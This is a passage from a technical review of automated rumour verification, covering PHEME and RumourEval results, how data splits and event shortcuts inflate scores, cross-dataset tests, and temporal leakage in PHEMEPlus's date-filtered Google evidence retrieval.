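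Stance evidently helps this system: its macro F1 was 0.434 with the stance-related numbers and 0.375 with the others, and a version without any stance training scored 0.362. But Dougrez-Lewis, Kochkina and colleagues report in their slides on SAVED that, against their expectation, the content of the conversation predicted veracity better than the way people expressed it. This is reason to doubt that people react to false rumours in a recognisable way whatever the event.

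VRoC uses an autoencoder to compress the text of individual tweets. Cheng and colleagues train it together with the classifier, so that the compressed version keeps what helps predict the label. They count 5,792 tweets in PHEME-5, about one per thread, so VRoC apparently uses only source tweets.

| System | Macro F1 | Accuracy | F1 for "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "true" | 0.226 | 0.511 | 0 |
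| NileTMRG, rebuilt by Kochkina and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.438 | – |
| Branch LSTM, verification only | 0.336 | 0.454 | – |
| Branch LSTM, all three tasks | 0.396 | 0.492 | 0.212 |
| SAVED | 0.434 | 0.528 | 0.164 |
| VRoC | 0.484 | 0.521 | 0.504 |

These results from 2018 to 2021 all use leave-one-event-out testing on PHEME-5, which gives much lower scores than testing on events that also appear in the training data. The results are weak, and even the two best accuracies are less than two percentage points above what always answering "true" would achieve.

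VRoC had the highest macro F1 and was the only one of the three newer systems that was reasonably good at recognising false rumours. Yet it seems to rely less on replies, as SAVED's creators observed, which casts some doubt on the idea that replies are the key to verification. SAVED's creators also found that the false rumours their own system got wrong were more often vague or made several statements at once. When a rumour is partly true, replies may support one part and deny another, and the thread's overall stance is then a poor guide to the label.

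The pooled scores also hide large differences between events. SAVED's F1 for "unverified" was 0.906 on Ferguson, where nearly every rumour has that label, but between 0.12 and 0.32 on the other four events, where it was poor at identifying which rumours would remain unresolved.

### What RumourEval added

The 2017 round of RumourEval had 28 test threads. Eight of them were about two new rumours, that Hillary Clinton had pneumonia and that the YouTuber Marina Joyce had been kidnapped. Eight teams entered the stance task. A branch LSTM won with an accuracy of 0.784, compared with 0.741 for labelling every tweet a comment.

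None of the five teams in the veracity task beat the baseline of 0.571. The best two each scored 0.536, a difference of one rumour out of 28, so the test was too small to rank systems reliably. Derczynski and colleagues also offered a version with outside evidence from Wikipedia articles and linked web pages as they stood before the tweet. This was an early form of the evidence cut-off that is so important for news articles. Only one team tried this version, and its score rose from 0.286 to 0.393, still far below the baseline.

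The 2019 round added Reddit conversations and new Twitter posts. *SemEval-2019 Task 7* (Gorrell, Kochkina and colleagues, 2019) reports 22 submissions, up from 13 in the previous round. According to Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues' paper on SAVED, the winning system used user credibility alongside more traditional features. *Measuring What Counts* (2020) re-evaluated the stance systems from both rounds and found that neither accuracy nor macro F1 was a robust measure on such imbalanced data. *Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models* (2024) notes that there was no third round.

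### Early replies and their limits

Some more recent results on PHEME threads are much higher, but they are for rumour detection rather than verification. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (February 2026) describes a system that often exceeds 85% accuracy on individual events, but does not restrict it to early replies.

That restriction matters for verification too. PHEME's threads include replies posted after the resolving tweet, when people had begun to deny false rumours in large numbers. A system that uses the whole thread may therefore be relying on people's reactions to a debunking. If so, its score doesn't show how well it would perform in the first hour.

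*Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (Gupta, Gorle and colleagues, 2026) tested early replies on 563 true or false PHEME rumours with at least 15 replies, using only the first 15. The fifteenth reply arrived after a median of 28.8 minutes, and within an hour in 71.6% of threads. This speed is the best argument for using replies, since the median false rumour in the 2016 sample stayed unresolved for more than 14 hours. But the advantage is limited to popular threads, because only about a third of the true and false rumours in PHEME-9 have at least 15 replies.

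Gupta and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to label each reply for stance, emotion and several other properties. They then trained classifiers on these labels and tested them on events left out of training. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen true rumour above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best set of reply labels reached 0.538. Features that don't depend on what people wrote, such as the timing of the replies and the shape of the thread, did equally well. Adding the language model's own judgements of whether each reply was accurate raised the figure only to 0.562.

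Nobody checked the model's labels against human ones, so some of this weakness may come from the labelling. But the result agrees with the 2016 finding that people mostly can't tell true rumours from false ones before they are resolved. The two Essien threads in the stance data show the same problem on a small scale. They contain six supporting tweets and six denials, so a majority vote would have tied, even though the rumour was false.

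Replies can still be valuable when they contain facts. After the Ottawa shootings, one user posted a picture and claimed that soldiers were back on guard at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier. Somebody replied that the photo dated from that morning, before the attack. A stance classifier would label this reply "deny", as it would an unsupported "apparently a hoax". The claim about when the photo was taken is the useful part for verification, because a fact checker can investigate it.

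## Why scores depend on how events are split

Some papers report much higher scores on PHEME than the reply-based systems in the previous section achieved, often because they split the data differently.

### Learning the event instead of the rumour

The simplest test is to shuffle all the threads, train on most of them and test on the rest. In PHEME, this random split puts tweets about the same event in both the training and test sets. Those tweets share names, places and hashtags, and often a label. For example, nearly all the Ferguson rumours are unverified. If a random four fifths of them were used for training, the training set would contain about 213 unverified Ferguson rumours and about 14 others. The project found these tweets by tracking #ferguson, so a system that answered "unverified" whenever the hashtag appeared would be right about 94% of the time, without having learned anything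 about why some rumours stay unresolved.

Suppose a system relied only on this shortcut, recognising the event and always giving that event's most common label: "true" for Sydney, Ottawa and Charlie Hebdo, "unverified" for Ferguson and "false" for Germanwings. Given the label counts, it would be right on 1,281 of the 1,972 rumours in PHEME-5, for an accuracy of 65.0% and a macro F1 of 0.570. Both figures are well above those of VRoC and SAVED, the best reply-era systems, even though this system could not distinguish between rumours about the same event.

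Recognising a thread's story is an even better shortcut, because all threads in a story have the same label and a random split puts threads from most of the larger stories in both the training and test sets. A system that recognised the Ferguson robbery story from its wording could repeat the label it had seen in training.

### Leave-one-event-out testing

To prevent these shortcuts, researchers train a system on four of the five events and test it on the fifth. They do this five times, training a new system and testing it on a different event each time, and usually pool the results.

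Ferguson then becomes the hardest event. In the other four events, 59% of rumours are true and only 18% are unverified, so a system that has learned these proportions will be biased towards the wrong labels. Kochkina and colleagues (2018) report that their branch LSTM trained on three tasks had an accuracy of 0.338 and a macro F1 of 0.189 on Ferguson, its lowest scores on any event. Always predicting "unverified" would have given 0.937 and 0.322.

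The two ways of testing can give very different scores. *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models* (Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work and reports a gap of up to around 38%. This matches the results in *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* (2020), where the same model had a macro F1 of 0.774 on PHEME with a random split and 0.395 with events kept apart. About half of the higher score therefore depended on training on other threads from the same events.

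### Event keywords and source cues

Many researchers also use Twitter15, which has 1,490 source tweets, and Twitter16, which has 818. Both have roughly equal numbers of true rumours, false rumours, unverified rumours and non-rumours, and many of the labels come from debunking websites such as Snopes. An "event" in these datasets is closer to a PHEME story, and Twitter15 has 298 events.

*Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) looks for shortcuts in Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME. The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 of its tweets are labelled "true", and 78 contain the words "paul walker". With a random split, his name predicts the label almost perfectly, even though it is no evidence that a claim is true. Some of the tweets in Twitter15 and Twitter16 are identical.

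To measure the effect, Wu and Hooi tested eight systems on two kinds of split, one that allowed the same event to appear in both training and test data and one that did not. Four systems used replies or how a tweet spread, and four were language models that classified text. For PHEME, they sampled 973 threads with about equal numbers of the four labels. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time on each dataset. The table gives the range of the eight systems' accuracies, averaged over 20 runs.

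| Dataset | Events mixed | Events separated |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
| PHEME sample | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

PHEME lost less, mainly because its scores were lower to begin with. A likely reason is that every large event in PHEME includes rumours of all three kinds, whereas each event in Twitter15 has a single label, so recognising the event helps less in predicting the label in PHEME. Wu and Hooi think the reason is that annotators labelled each PHEME tweet independently, which would weaken the link between event and label. This is doubtful because the journalists judged whole stories.

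Another shortcut uses the number and timing of responses to a tweet instead of its words. Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine tweets from several earlier collections. In Twitter16, all the tweets from Zubiaga and colleagues' 2016 paper on PHEME are labelled "true", and they spread quickly and drew relatively few responses. To isolate such cues, Wu and Hooi gave a simple classifier only the number of comments and reposts each tweet had received and the length of time over which they arrived. With events separated, this classifier was right on 44.2% of Twitter15 and 55.6% of Twitter16, better than all eight systems. On PHEME, which has a single source, it scored 26.9%, about as well as guessing. A classifier can therefore still use this shortcut in Twitter15 and Twitter16 after events are separated, but apparently not in PHEME.

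Wu and Hooi also found labels that did not fit the tweet. Snopes had judged a claim about the airliner MH17 false because of a fabricated picture. In Twitter15, a tweet linking to an authentic Reuters photograph is also labelled "false", apparently because it shared keywords with the claim.

### Splitting by date

A newsroom would train a system on past rumours and use it on new ones. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras imitated this in *It's about Time* (2023) by sorting each dataset by date, then training classifiers on the earliest 70% of posts, tuning them on the next 10% and testing them on the latest 20%. Their task was two-label rumour detection, not verification, but the effect of the split is still informative.

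On PHEME, the language model BERT had a macro F1 of 0.848 with random splits, 0.737 with the chronological split and 0.707 with leave-one-event-out testing. On Twitter15, its score fell from 0.879 with random splits to 0.529 with the chronological split, which is little better than guessing between two labels.

The chronological split was probably easier than leave-one-event-out testing because it puts threads from the same event in both the training and test data. Judging by the size of each event, both cuts fall within Charlie Hebdo, leaving about 800 of its threads in the training data and about 690 in the test data. The test data also includes all of Germanwings.

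Mu and colleagues point out near-duplicates, such as two tweets that differ only in having "happening now" or "right now" before "in #ferguson". With a random split, 181 of the 1,161 PHEME test posts (16%) closely matched a training post, compared with 39 after a chronological split. BERT classified 87% of test posts correctly with the random split and 74% with the chronological split. Near-duplicates explain little of this gap, because the published counts imply that BERT was still right on 86% of the random split's test posts without one. Most of the advantage must come from looser similarities, such as shared topics and names.

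In *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested whether using replies and user profiles makes systems less dependent on such similarities. They used five datasets, including Twitter15 and Twitter16 but not PHEME. On Twitter15, BiGCN, which uses the tree of replies, had an accuracy of 0.838 with random splits. This fell to 0.415 when it was trained on older tweets and tested on the newest, and to 0.498 with the order reversed.

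Mu and colleagues also trained a simpler classifier on the source tweet and its author's profile. On Twitter15, its accuracy was 0.739 with a random split and 0.413 with a chronological one. Without the source tweet, the figures were 0.383 and 0.375, so almost all of this classifier's benefit from a random split came from the tweet's text.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Even with a careful split, the training and test data come from the same collection, with the same selection rules and annotators. In their 2023 study, Kochkina and colleagues therefore trained five systems on one dataset and tested them on another. The systems were the branch LSTM, SAVED, BiGCN, TD-RvNN (another reply-tree system), and BERT, which received only the source tweet. For these tests they used all nine PHEME events and all four labels, including "non-rumour".

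The table gives macro F1. The scores within PHEME come from leave-one-event-out testing, while those within Twitter15 come from five folds that mix events.

| System | Within PHEME | PHEME to Twitter15 | Within Twitter15 | Twitter15 to PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch LSTM | 0.299 | 0.206 | 0.597 | 0.244 |
| TD-RvNN | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.723 | 0.201 |
| BiGCN | 0.314 | 0.376 | 0.860 | 0.194 |
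| SAVED | 0.298 | 0.307 | 0.661 | 0.167 |
| BERT | 0.336 | 0.327 | 0.865 | 0.157 |

The average score of systems trained on Twitter15 fell from 0.741 to 0.193 when they were tested on PHEME. For systems trained on PHEME, it fell only from 0.309 to 0.297 when they were tested on Twitter15. Leave-one-event-out testing had thus given a much more realistic estimate of how systems would perform on other data, although their scores had little room to fall, since guessing in a dataset's own label proportions would give about 0.25.

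The ranking of the systems also changed. BERT was the best system when trained and tested on Twitter15 but the worst when trained on Twitter15 and tested on PHEME, while the branch LSTM went from last to first.

Differences in label proportions probably explain some of the fall. About 63% of the PHEME threads are non-rumours, compared with 26% of the Twitter15 threads in this study. However, Twitter16 contains a few PHEME tweets, which could make transfer to that dataset look slightly better than it is.

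### Testing on COVID-19 rumours

PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16 date from roughly the same period. To test the systems on later rumours, Kochkina and colleagues built COVID-RV, a set of 775 Twitter conversations from January to November 2020. They started with 62 false claims about COVID-19, such as that vitamin C cures it, and searched for tweets about each claim that had been retweeted more than 100 times. Crowd workers checked whether the tweets were relevant, and volunteers judged whether each tweet agreed with the claim. Tweets that agreed received the label "false", and those that disagreed received "true".

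"True" means something different in COVID-RV than in PHEME. Every true tweet in COVID-RV rejects a falsehood, whereas most true rumours in PHEME report something that happened. A PHEME tweet denying a false story would inherit the story's label, "false". Poor results on COVID-RV may therefore be partly due to the change in what the labels mean, and not only to the new topic.

Kochkina and colleagues trained each of the five systems on six combinations of the older datasets before testing it. They did the same with versions of BERT and SAVED that had also been exposed to unlabelled COVID-19 tweets. None of the 42 results beat the macro F1 of 0.285 obtained by always answering "true", and the only system to equal that score labelled every tweet true.

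The test was arguably unfair because COVID-RV has only two labels, while the systems could also answer "unverified" and, in most cases, "non-rumour". The COVID-19 version of BERT, when trained on PHEME with four labels, gave only those two extra answers and scored zero. The per-label results imply that the scoring made the problem worse, because a system's macro F1 included a zero for each absent label it had used, while the baseline's averaged only two labels. SAVED, trained on PHEME's rumours, had an F1 of 0.39 for "true" and 0.30 for "false". These average about 0.35, which beats the baseline, but its published macro F1 was 0.231.

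Kochkina and colleagues addressed the mismatch by running four of the systems with only two labels. On COVID-RV, 19 of the 20 results then beat always answering "true", so the extra labels had exaggerated the failure. But the systems still did not work well. Only three results beat the macro F1 of about 0.49 that tossing a coin would give, and the best was 0.520. BERT's score fell from 0.927 within Twitter15 to 0.411 on COVID-RV.

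### Vocabulary distance and a few new examples

Kochkina and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar vocabulary caused much of the drop. They measured the distance between test and training data with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P \| Q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of all words in the test data that are word $i$, and $q_i$ is its share in the training data. The distance is zero if every word has the same share in both, and it grows when words common in the test data are rare in the training data. Across pairs of training and test sets, the systems' average accuracy tended to be lower when this distance was greater (correlation −0.76). Two simpler measures of shared vocabulary had correlations of only about 0.3 with accuracy.

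The correlation of −0.76 is weaker evidence than it appears because the comparison includes three cases in which training and test data came from the same dataset, where the distance is small and accuracy is high for several reasons. For the eight cases with entirely separate datasets, the published averages give a correlation of about −0.5. Distance also fails to predict which direction of transfer is harder. It was greater from PHEME to Twitter15 than in the opposite direction, yet average accuracy was higher, at 0.353 compared with 0.183.

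In another experiment, Kochkina and colleagues added a few labelled COVID-RV conversations to the combined training data (few-shot learning). BERT's accuracy rose from 0.03 to 0.58 with one conversation per claim, and to 0.60 with three. With three per claim, average accuracy across the systems rose from 0.220 to 0.505. The vocabulary distance hardly changed, from 0.512 to 0.499, so something other than vocabulary must explain most of the improvement.

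Much of the improvement seems to come from learning the new label proportions. About 60% of the test conversations are false, so always answering "false" would also give an accuracy of about 0.60. With three examples per claim, BERT correctly labelled 98% of the false conversations but only 16% of the true ones. The added conversations also covered the same claims as the test data, so a system could learn facts from them that it would not have for a new rumour.

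### What leave-one-event-out testing leaves uncontrolled

Testing on events kept out of training removes the largest shortcut in PHEME, but leaves only five large events to test on. They range from 238 to 522 rumours, and Sydney, Ottawa and Charlie Hebdo together contain 74% of the total. The macro F1 of the three-task branch LSTM ranged from 0.189 on Ferguson to 0.429 on Germanwings. Its score was 0.396 when predictions from all five events were pooled, but the average of its five event scores is 0.329. Both methods are defensible, and the difference between them is larger than the 0.038 gap between this system and SAVED. With so few events, a small lead in the pooled score is weak evidence that one system will do better on a new event.

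Adding PHEME's four smaller events helps little, because each consists mainly of one story with one label. In Kochkina and colleagues' 2018 tests, the score of the branch LSTM trained only on verification fell from 0.336 on PHEME-5 to 0.259 on PHEME-9. The choice of test events can also change the task. *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (2025) includes a test on Ferguson, Prince and Essien, and by PHEME-9's counts, only 10 of the 527 rumours from those events are true. In the paper's tests on new events, later data and other datasets, BiGCN did worst of the trained systems, although it was a close second on the ordinary PHEME test.

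Tuning can give a system information about an event held out for testing. In 2018, Kochkina and colleagues chose their system's settings using Charlie Hebdo, which was also one of their five test events. *Lifelong Evolution* (2025) reports fake news detection accuracies of 82% to 87% on new PHEME events, but its method uses some labelled examples from the new event. This is reasonable if a newsroom can label a few posts quickly, but the scores don't show how well the system would do before any posts were labelled.

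The left-out event may also closely resemble the others. Ottawa, Sydney and Charlie Hebdo were all attacks by gunmen, so a system tested on one of them has seen two similar events in training. It may also have trained on events that happened after the one it is tested on. A system gains less from such similarities when it is tested on rumours of a different kind and period. *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (2025) takes this approach to rumour detection, training on PHEME and other older Twitter data and testing on COVID-19 posts.

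Leaving an event out of the training threads does not remove it from a language model's pretraining data. Mu and colleagues raised this concern even about BERT, which was trained after these datasets appeared.

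## How PHEMEPlus finds news articles for each rumour

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues searched the web for news about each of the 1,972 rumours in PHEME-5, to supply the facts that threads usually lack. They chose Google because it ranks well-known news sources highly and can filter results by date. Wikipedia seemed less suitable because its page on an unfolding event may be out of date or contain unchecked errors.

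### From a tweet to a search query

The procedure has five steps:

1. Clean the tweet. Remove web links, replace each mention of another user with the word "user", and split compound hashtags into words. Hashtags in the middle of the tweet stay in place because they are part of the sentence. Those at the end go into brackets as alternative search terms.
2. Turn the cleaned tweet into a query, either whole or shortened.
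3. Put Google's "before:" operator and the tweet's date at the front, to restrict the search to older pages.
4. Run the search and take the top results, skipping any page that lacks a title or body text.
5. Store the title and text of each remaining page with the rumour.

One of the rumours dates from 9 January 2015, two days after the attack on Charlie Hebdo. The tweet reported that the suspects were thought to have taken a hostage and to be hiding in a small industrial town north-east of Paris. (The town was Dammartin-en-Goële.) It began with "MORE:" and ended with a link and the hashtag #CharlieHebdo. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues compared three ways of turning such a tweet into a query:

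| Method | How it works | Result for this tweet, after "before:2015-01-09" |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned tweet | Uses the whole sentence | The full text, from "MORE" to "Paris" |
| Parser | Stanza, a program that analyses grammar, finds each word's role in the sentence, and only words in nine chosen roles stay | "(Charlie Hebdo) Massacre suspects small industrial town northeast" |
| Triples | ClausIE, a program that extracts statements as subject, predicate and object, finds these parts, and all other words go | The full text without "MORE" and "and", plus "(Charlie Hebdo)" |

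The researchers adjusted the parser's list of roles by hand until the queries resembled what one of them would have typed. The result is poor for this tweet because the query omits the word "hostage", the tweet's main news, and so gives no indication of what the suspects were doing in the town.

### Which query found the most relevant articles

To compare the methods without training a verification system on each, Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues measured how closely the retrieved articles resembled other texts. All three of their measures represent words as vectors and rely on cosine similarity, which for two vectors $a$ and $b$ is

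$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Vectors for unrelated words are roughly at right angles.

- **URL words** uses the fact that news sites often put words from the headline in a page's address. It compares the words in each retrieved page's address with those in the addresses that people posted in the replies.
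- **GloVe**, named after a set of word vectors, compares the tweet with the article's title and first two paragraphs and averages the three similarities. It ignores words that have no vector, which may include the names most specific to the event.
- **BERTScore** makes the same comparison with vectors from BERT, which depend on the words around each word.

| Measure | Cleaned tweet | Triples | Parser |
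|---|---|---|---|
| URL words | 0.802 | 0.795 | 0.777 |
| GloVe | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.651 |
| BERTScore | 0.826 | 0.825 | 0.825 |

The cleaned tweet performed best on every measure, so PHEMEPlus uses it. This surprised the researchers, who had expected keywords to work better. They suggest that Google can use full sentences because it now has models such as BERT.

The margins over the triples method are only 0.007, 0.001 and 0.001. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues argue that the order is the same on each measure, and that the gaps look larger when compared with the scores of random queries and of queries written to find a target article. But they don't publish those scores or any estimate of chance variation. GloVe and BERTScore are also inherently biased towards the winning method, because they compare articles with the tweet and only that method searches for the whole tweet. In the printed example,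 only the two shortened queries include "(Charlie Hebdo)", so the methods may have differed in more than query length.

The URL measure uses an external standard, the links in replies, but this standard is skewed towards a rumour's supporters. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues cite Kochkina's earlier finding that, in the threads with stance labels, links appeared in 33% of supporting comments and only 8% of denials. An article can therefore score well by resembling what a rumour's supporters were sharing.

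### Why a similar article may not help

None of the three measures shows whether an article helps to settle the rumour. A report that only repeated the tweet might score highest. A headline reporting that the suspects had taken a hostage near Paris and one reporting that police denied it would both be very similar to the tweet, although the first supports it and the second refutes it. An article about the previous day's manhunt would also score well because it would mention the massacre, the suspects and Paris, but it could not show whether anyone had taken a hostage the next morning.

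*Assessing the Reasoning Abilities of ChatGPT in the Context of Claim Verification* (Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of evidence that is closely related to a tweet but does not settle its claims. The tweet, about the Sydney siege, said that the city's airspace had not been closed and that police had not arrested a second suspect. The evidence describes the siege and its single gunman in detail, but mentions neither the airspace nor any arrest. The annotators had to guess that there was no second suspect because the reports named only one.

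For that 2024 dataset, the researchers picked PHEME rumours by hand and required enough evidence to justify every "true" or "false" label. They describe the dataset as notably easier than PHEMEPlus, where an automatic search supplies articles that may not provide enough evidence.

### What the searches returned

All but two rumours have at least one article, and none has more than ten. The averages below are calculated from the number of articles Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues give for each event.

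| Event | Rumours | Articles | Articles per rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney siege | 522 | 4,436 | 8.5 |
| Ottawa shooting | 470 | 4,020 | 8.6 |
| Charlie Hebdo | 458 | 3,941 | 8.6 |
| Ferguson | 284 | 2,473 | 8.7 |
| Germanwings crash | 238 | 2,057 | 8.6 |
| PHEMEPlus | 1,972 | 16,927 | 8.6 |

The averages are almost identical, although the events differed greatly in length and in how much the press knew. Google returns something for nearly any query, so almost any rumour would get an article, and the averages probably reflect the limit on results per rumour more than the amount of reporting.

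The published counts also conflict. A second table gives 13,255 pages from web search, of which 12,008 are not empty, even though both tables describe results for the cleaned-tweet method. The paper doesn't explain the difference. According to the paper, the researchers collected the top five non-empty results for each query, but five per rumour would give at most 9,860 articles, fewer than either total. Ten per rumour would allow up to 19,720. Perhaps they used five results to compare the query methods and up to ten for the final dataset. Anyone using PHEMEPlus should count the articles in their own copy and report the number.

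Many articles appear under several rumours. The 12,008 non-empty pages include only 3,425 distinct ones, so each appears about 3.5 times on average. Some repetition is desirable because threads about the same story should lead to the same reporting, and PHEME-5 has about eight threads per story. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues take the figures as a sign that Google's results depended on the content of each tweet and were not one standard list for the whole event.

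The searches mostly found different pages from those Twitter users had linked to. Replies linked to 601 distinct pages, about 100 of which were also among the 3,817 distinct pages (including empty ones) from web search. That is under 3% of the search results but about 17% of the pages linked in replies. The shared pages were nearly all news articles, and the researchers suspect that many came from news organisations tweeting their own stories. Links in replies more often led to videos or social media posts, and 23% led to empty pages, compared with 9% of the search results. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues consider the links in replies a potentially less useful source of evidence, which is in tension with using their addresses as the standard in the URL measure.

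### Where the evidence cut-off falls

The date filter is meant to keep later debunkings out of PHEMEPlus. It sets an evidence cut-off, a date after which no article may count as evidence. Researchers have described this cut-off in four ways, and the choice matters a good deal for the tweet about the hostage:

| Description of the cut-off | Who gives it | Latest article allowed for the tweet of 9 January |
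|---|---|---|
| Before the date of the tweet | Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues, on the search | 8 January |
| No later than the day of the tweet | Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues, on related datasets | End of 9 January |
| Within two days of the event | Akhter and colleagues, in their text | 9 January, if counted from the attack |
| No later than the time of the claim | Akhter and colleagues, in a formula | The moment of the tweet |

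The first rule excludes all direct evidence about the claim, because the hostage-taking had not yet happened on 8 January. The second lets in articles about the outcome, because by the evening of 9 January news sites were reporting that police had killed both suspects in Dammartin-en-Goële. Akhter and colleagues write that the time limit prevents leakage from later reporting, but that would be true only under the first or last rule, and only if the filter worked perfectly. The last rule is the most realistic, but "before:" can't enforce it because it accepts only dates, not times.

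The same problem affects every rumour posted on the day an event began. For a tweet written during the Ottawa shootings on 22 October 2014, a search that excluded that day would return only articles published before the shootings began. If the search included that day, it would also return articles confirming many true rumours, since the median true rumour in PHEME's annotated sample took about two hours to resolve.

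Time zones make the boundary even less precise. Police stormed the Sydney café at about 2:10 on a Tuesday morning, which was still Monday afternoon in UTC, the standard Twitter uses for its timestamps. With UTC dates, a same-day rule would admit reports of the siege's end as evidence for tweets posted up to 15 hours earlier, when the siege had just begun.

We can't tell from Google's operator which rule PHEMEPlus follows. Search Engine Land quotes Google's explanation that "before:2008-01-01" returns content from 2007 and earlier, which would exclude the named day. But *New Google Search Commands before: & after:*, a post on the marketing blog Marketing Syrup, reports a test in which both operators returned a page from the named day. Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, says in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google before: & after: Operators Still In Beta Six Years Later* that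 it can be hard for Google to know a document's exact date. The cut-off may therefore vary from page to page. The only way to find out is to check the publication dates of the articles in the dataset.

### How later knowledge gets past a date filter

Even a date filter with a clear cutoff can fail, because it uses the date recorded for a page, and some of the text may have been written at a different time. Google describes this date as an estimate of when the page was published or significantly updated. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues published PHEMEPlus in 2022, so they may have downloaded a 2015 article up to seven years after it first appeared, including any changes made since.

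Forecasting researchers have studied this problem closely because they often test systems on past questions and need to hide the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that publishers update pages without changing the date, and that comments, adverts and sidebars can show current material beside an old article. When the researchers limited a Google search to January to September 2024, it returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, which was announced in October.

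Sidebars and adverts may be a problem in PHEMEPlus too. Akhter and colleagues had to remove hyperlinks and embedded adverts from its evidence before using it, so the stored text evidently includes more than the articles. It could also include a link to a newer story whose headline gives the rumour's outcome.

A Google search limited to old pages can still leak later knowledge, because Google orders those pages with its current ranking. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, they found prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. They present this as strong circumstantial evidence, since nobody can rerun the search with Google's 2018 ranking. A PHEMEPlus search might similarly favour an old page about Dammartin-en-Goële because the town later became known for the siege. Dougrez-Lewis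 and colleagues trust Google's results partly because PageRank, which ranks pages by the links they receive, favours heavily cited sites. But a page also collects links after the event, and a report that proved right may well attract more of them than one that proved wrong.

### How much leaks through

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of date filters. It took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, generated 10 to 20 queries for each, and used "before:" to limit Google to the period before the question opened. A language model then read the 38,879 resulting pages and scored how much each revealed about later events. A third of the pages contained information from after the cut-off. At least one page gave a major clue to the outcome for 71% of the questions, and at least one revealed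 the answer for 41%. With DuckDuckGo's date filter, these figures were 81% and 55%.

Some of the leaks would be hard to catch by checking dates. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Another, a detailed timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025, revealed the answer to a question about war by 2024 because it listed no war.

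El Lahib and colleagues also measured how leakage affects forecasts, using 93 yes-or-no questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. A language model scored 0.242 with pages free of later information, almost the same as the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. It scored 0.108 with pages containing major clues or the answer. They had selected questions for which at least one page gave away the answer, so the experiment shows the effect of severe leakage, not the average effect.

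These percentages don't transfer directly to PHEMEPlus. El Lahib and colleagues collected about 100 pages per question, while PHEMEPlus has at most ten per rumour, so it has fewer chances to include a page that leaks later information. Their questions also often stayed open for months or years, like the topics that continually updated trackers and timelines cover. But leakage was higher for older cut-offs, rising from 27% of Google's pages for questions opened in 2025 to 46% for those from 2021, and the PHEME events were already about seven years old in 2022.

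*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) introduces QuanTemp++, a collection of claims about numbers, whose creators also added "before:" to their search queries. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, found that only 4.1% of its evidence was dated after the claim, and that removing this later evidence made almost no difference to a language model's accuracy. The 4.1% figure probably underestimates the leakage, because they took most of the dates from web addresses and search results. A page that someone edited later under its old date would pass this check just as it passed Google's filter.

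Lu and Setiawan also examined AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with web evidence, which El Lahib and colleagues cite as another project that relied on date filtering. Of the pieces of evidence with a reliable date, 19% dated from after the claim. A language model judged 84.4% of claims correctly when given all the evidence, and 78.2% when given only evidence that could be shown to date from the day of the claim or earlier. Much of the gap arose because more than half the claims had no evidence left after this restriction. For claims that still had evidence, the gap was 3.1 percentage points, which Lu and Setiawan treat as an upper limit on the benefit of hindsight. An effect of that size in PHEMEPlus would make it hard to compare systems with similar scores.

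An article published after a claim doesn't always leak the answer. The 2022 paper *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* counts evidence as leaked if it relies on someone's verification of the same claim or adds facts that were unknown when the claim appeared. The paper applies this definition by hand and accepts an article published four weeks after a claim about a Coca-Cola campaign, because the article reported the original incident without mentioning the claim or its verification. A strict date filter would discard such an article. This matters for breaking news because newspapers often publish their first careful account of an event the next day.

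### Repairing the cut-off

One remedy is to inspect pages after the search, since a page with an old date may contain newer information. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does this with a second check. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues report no such check for PHEMEPlus. Paleka and colleagues warn that discarding updated pages has a drawback, because the original version may have contained mistaken reporting that would have misled a system at the time. Removing that reporting makes the information available then look more reliable than it was.

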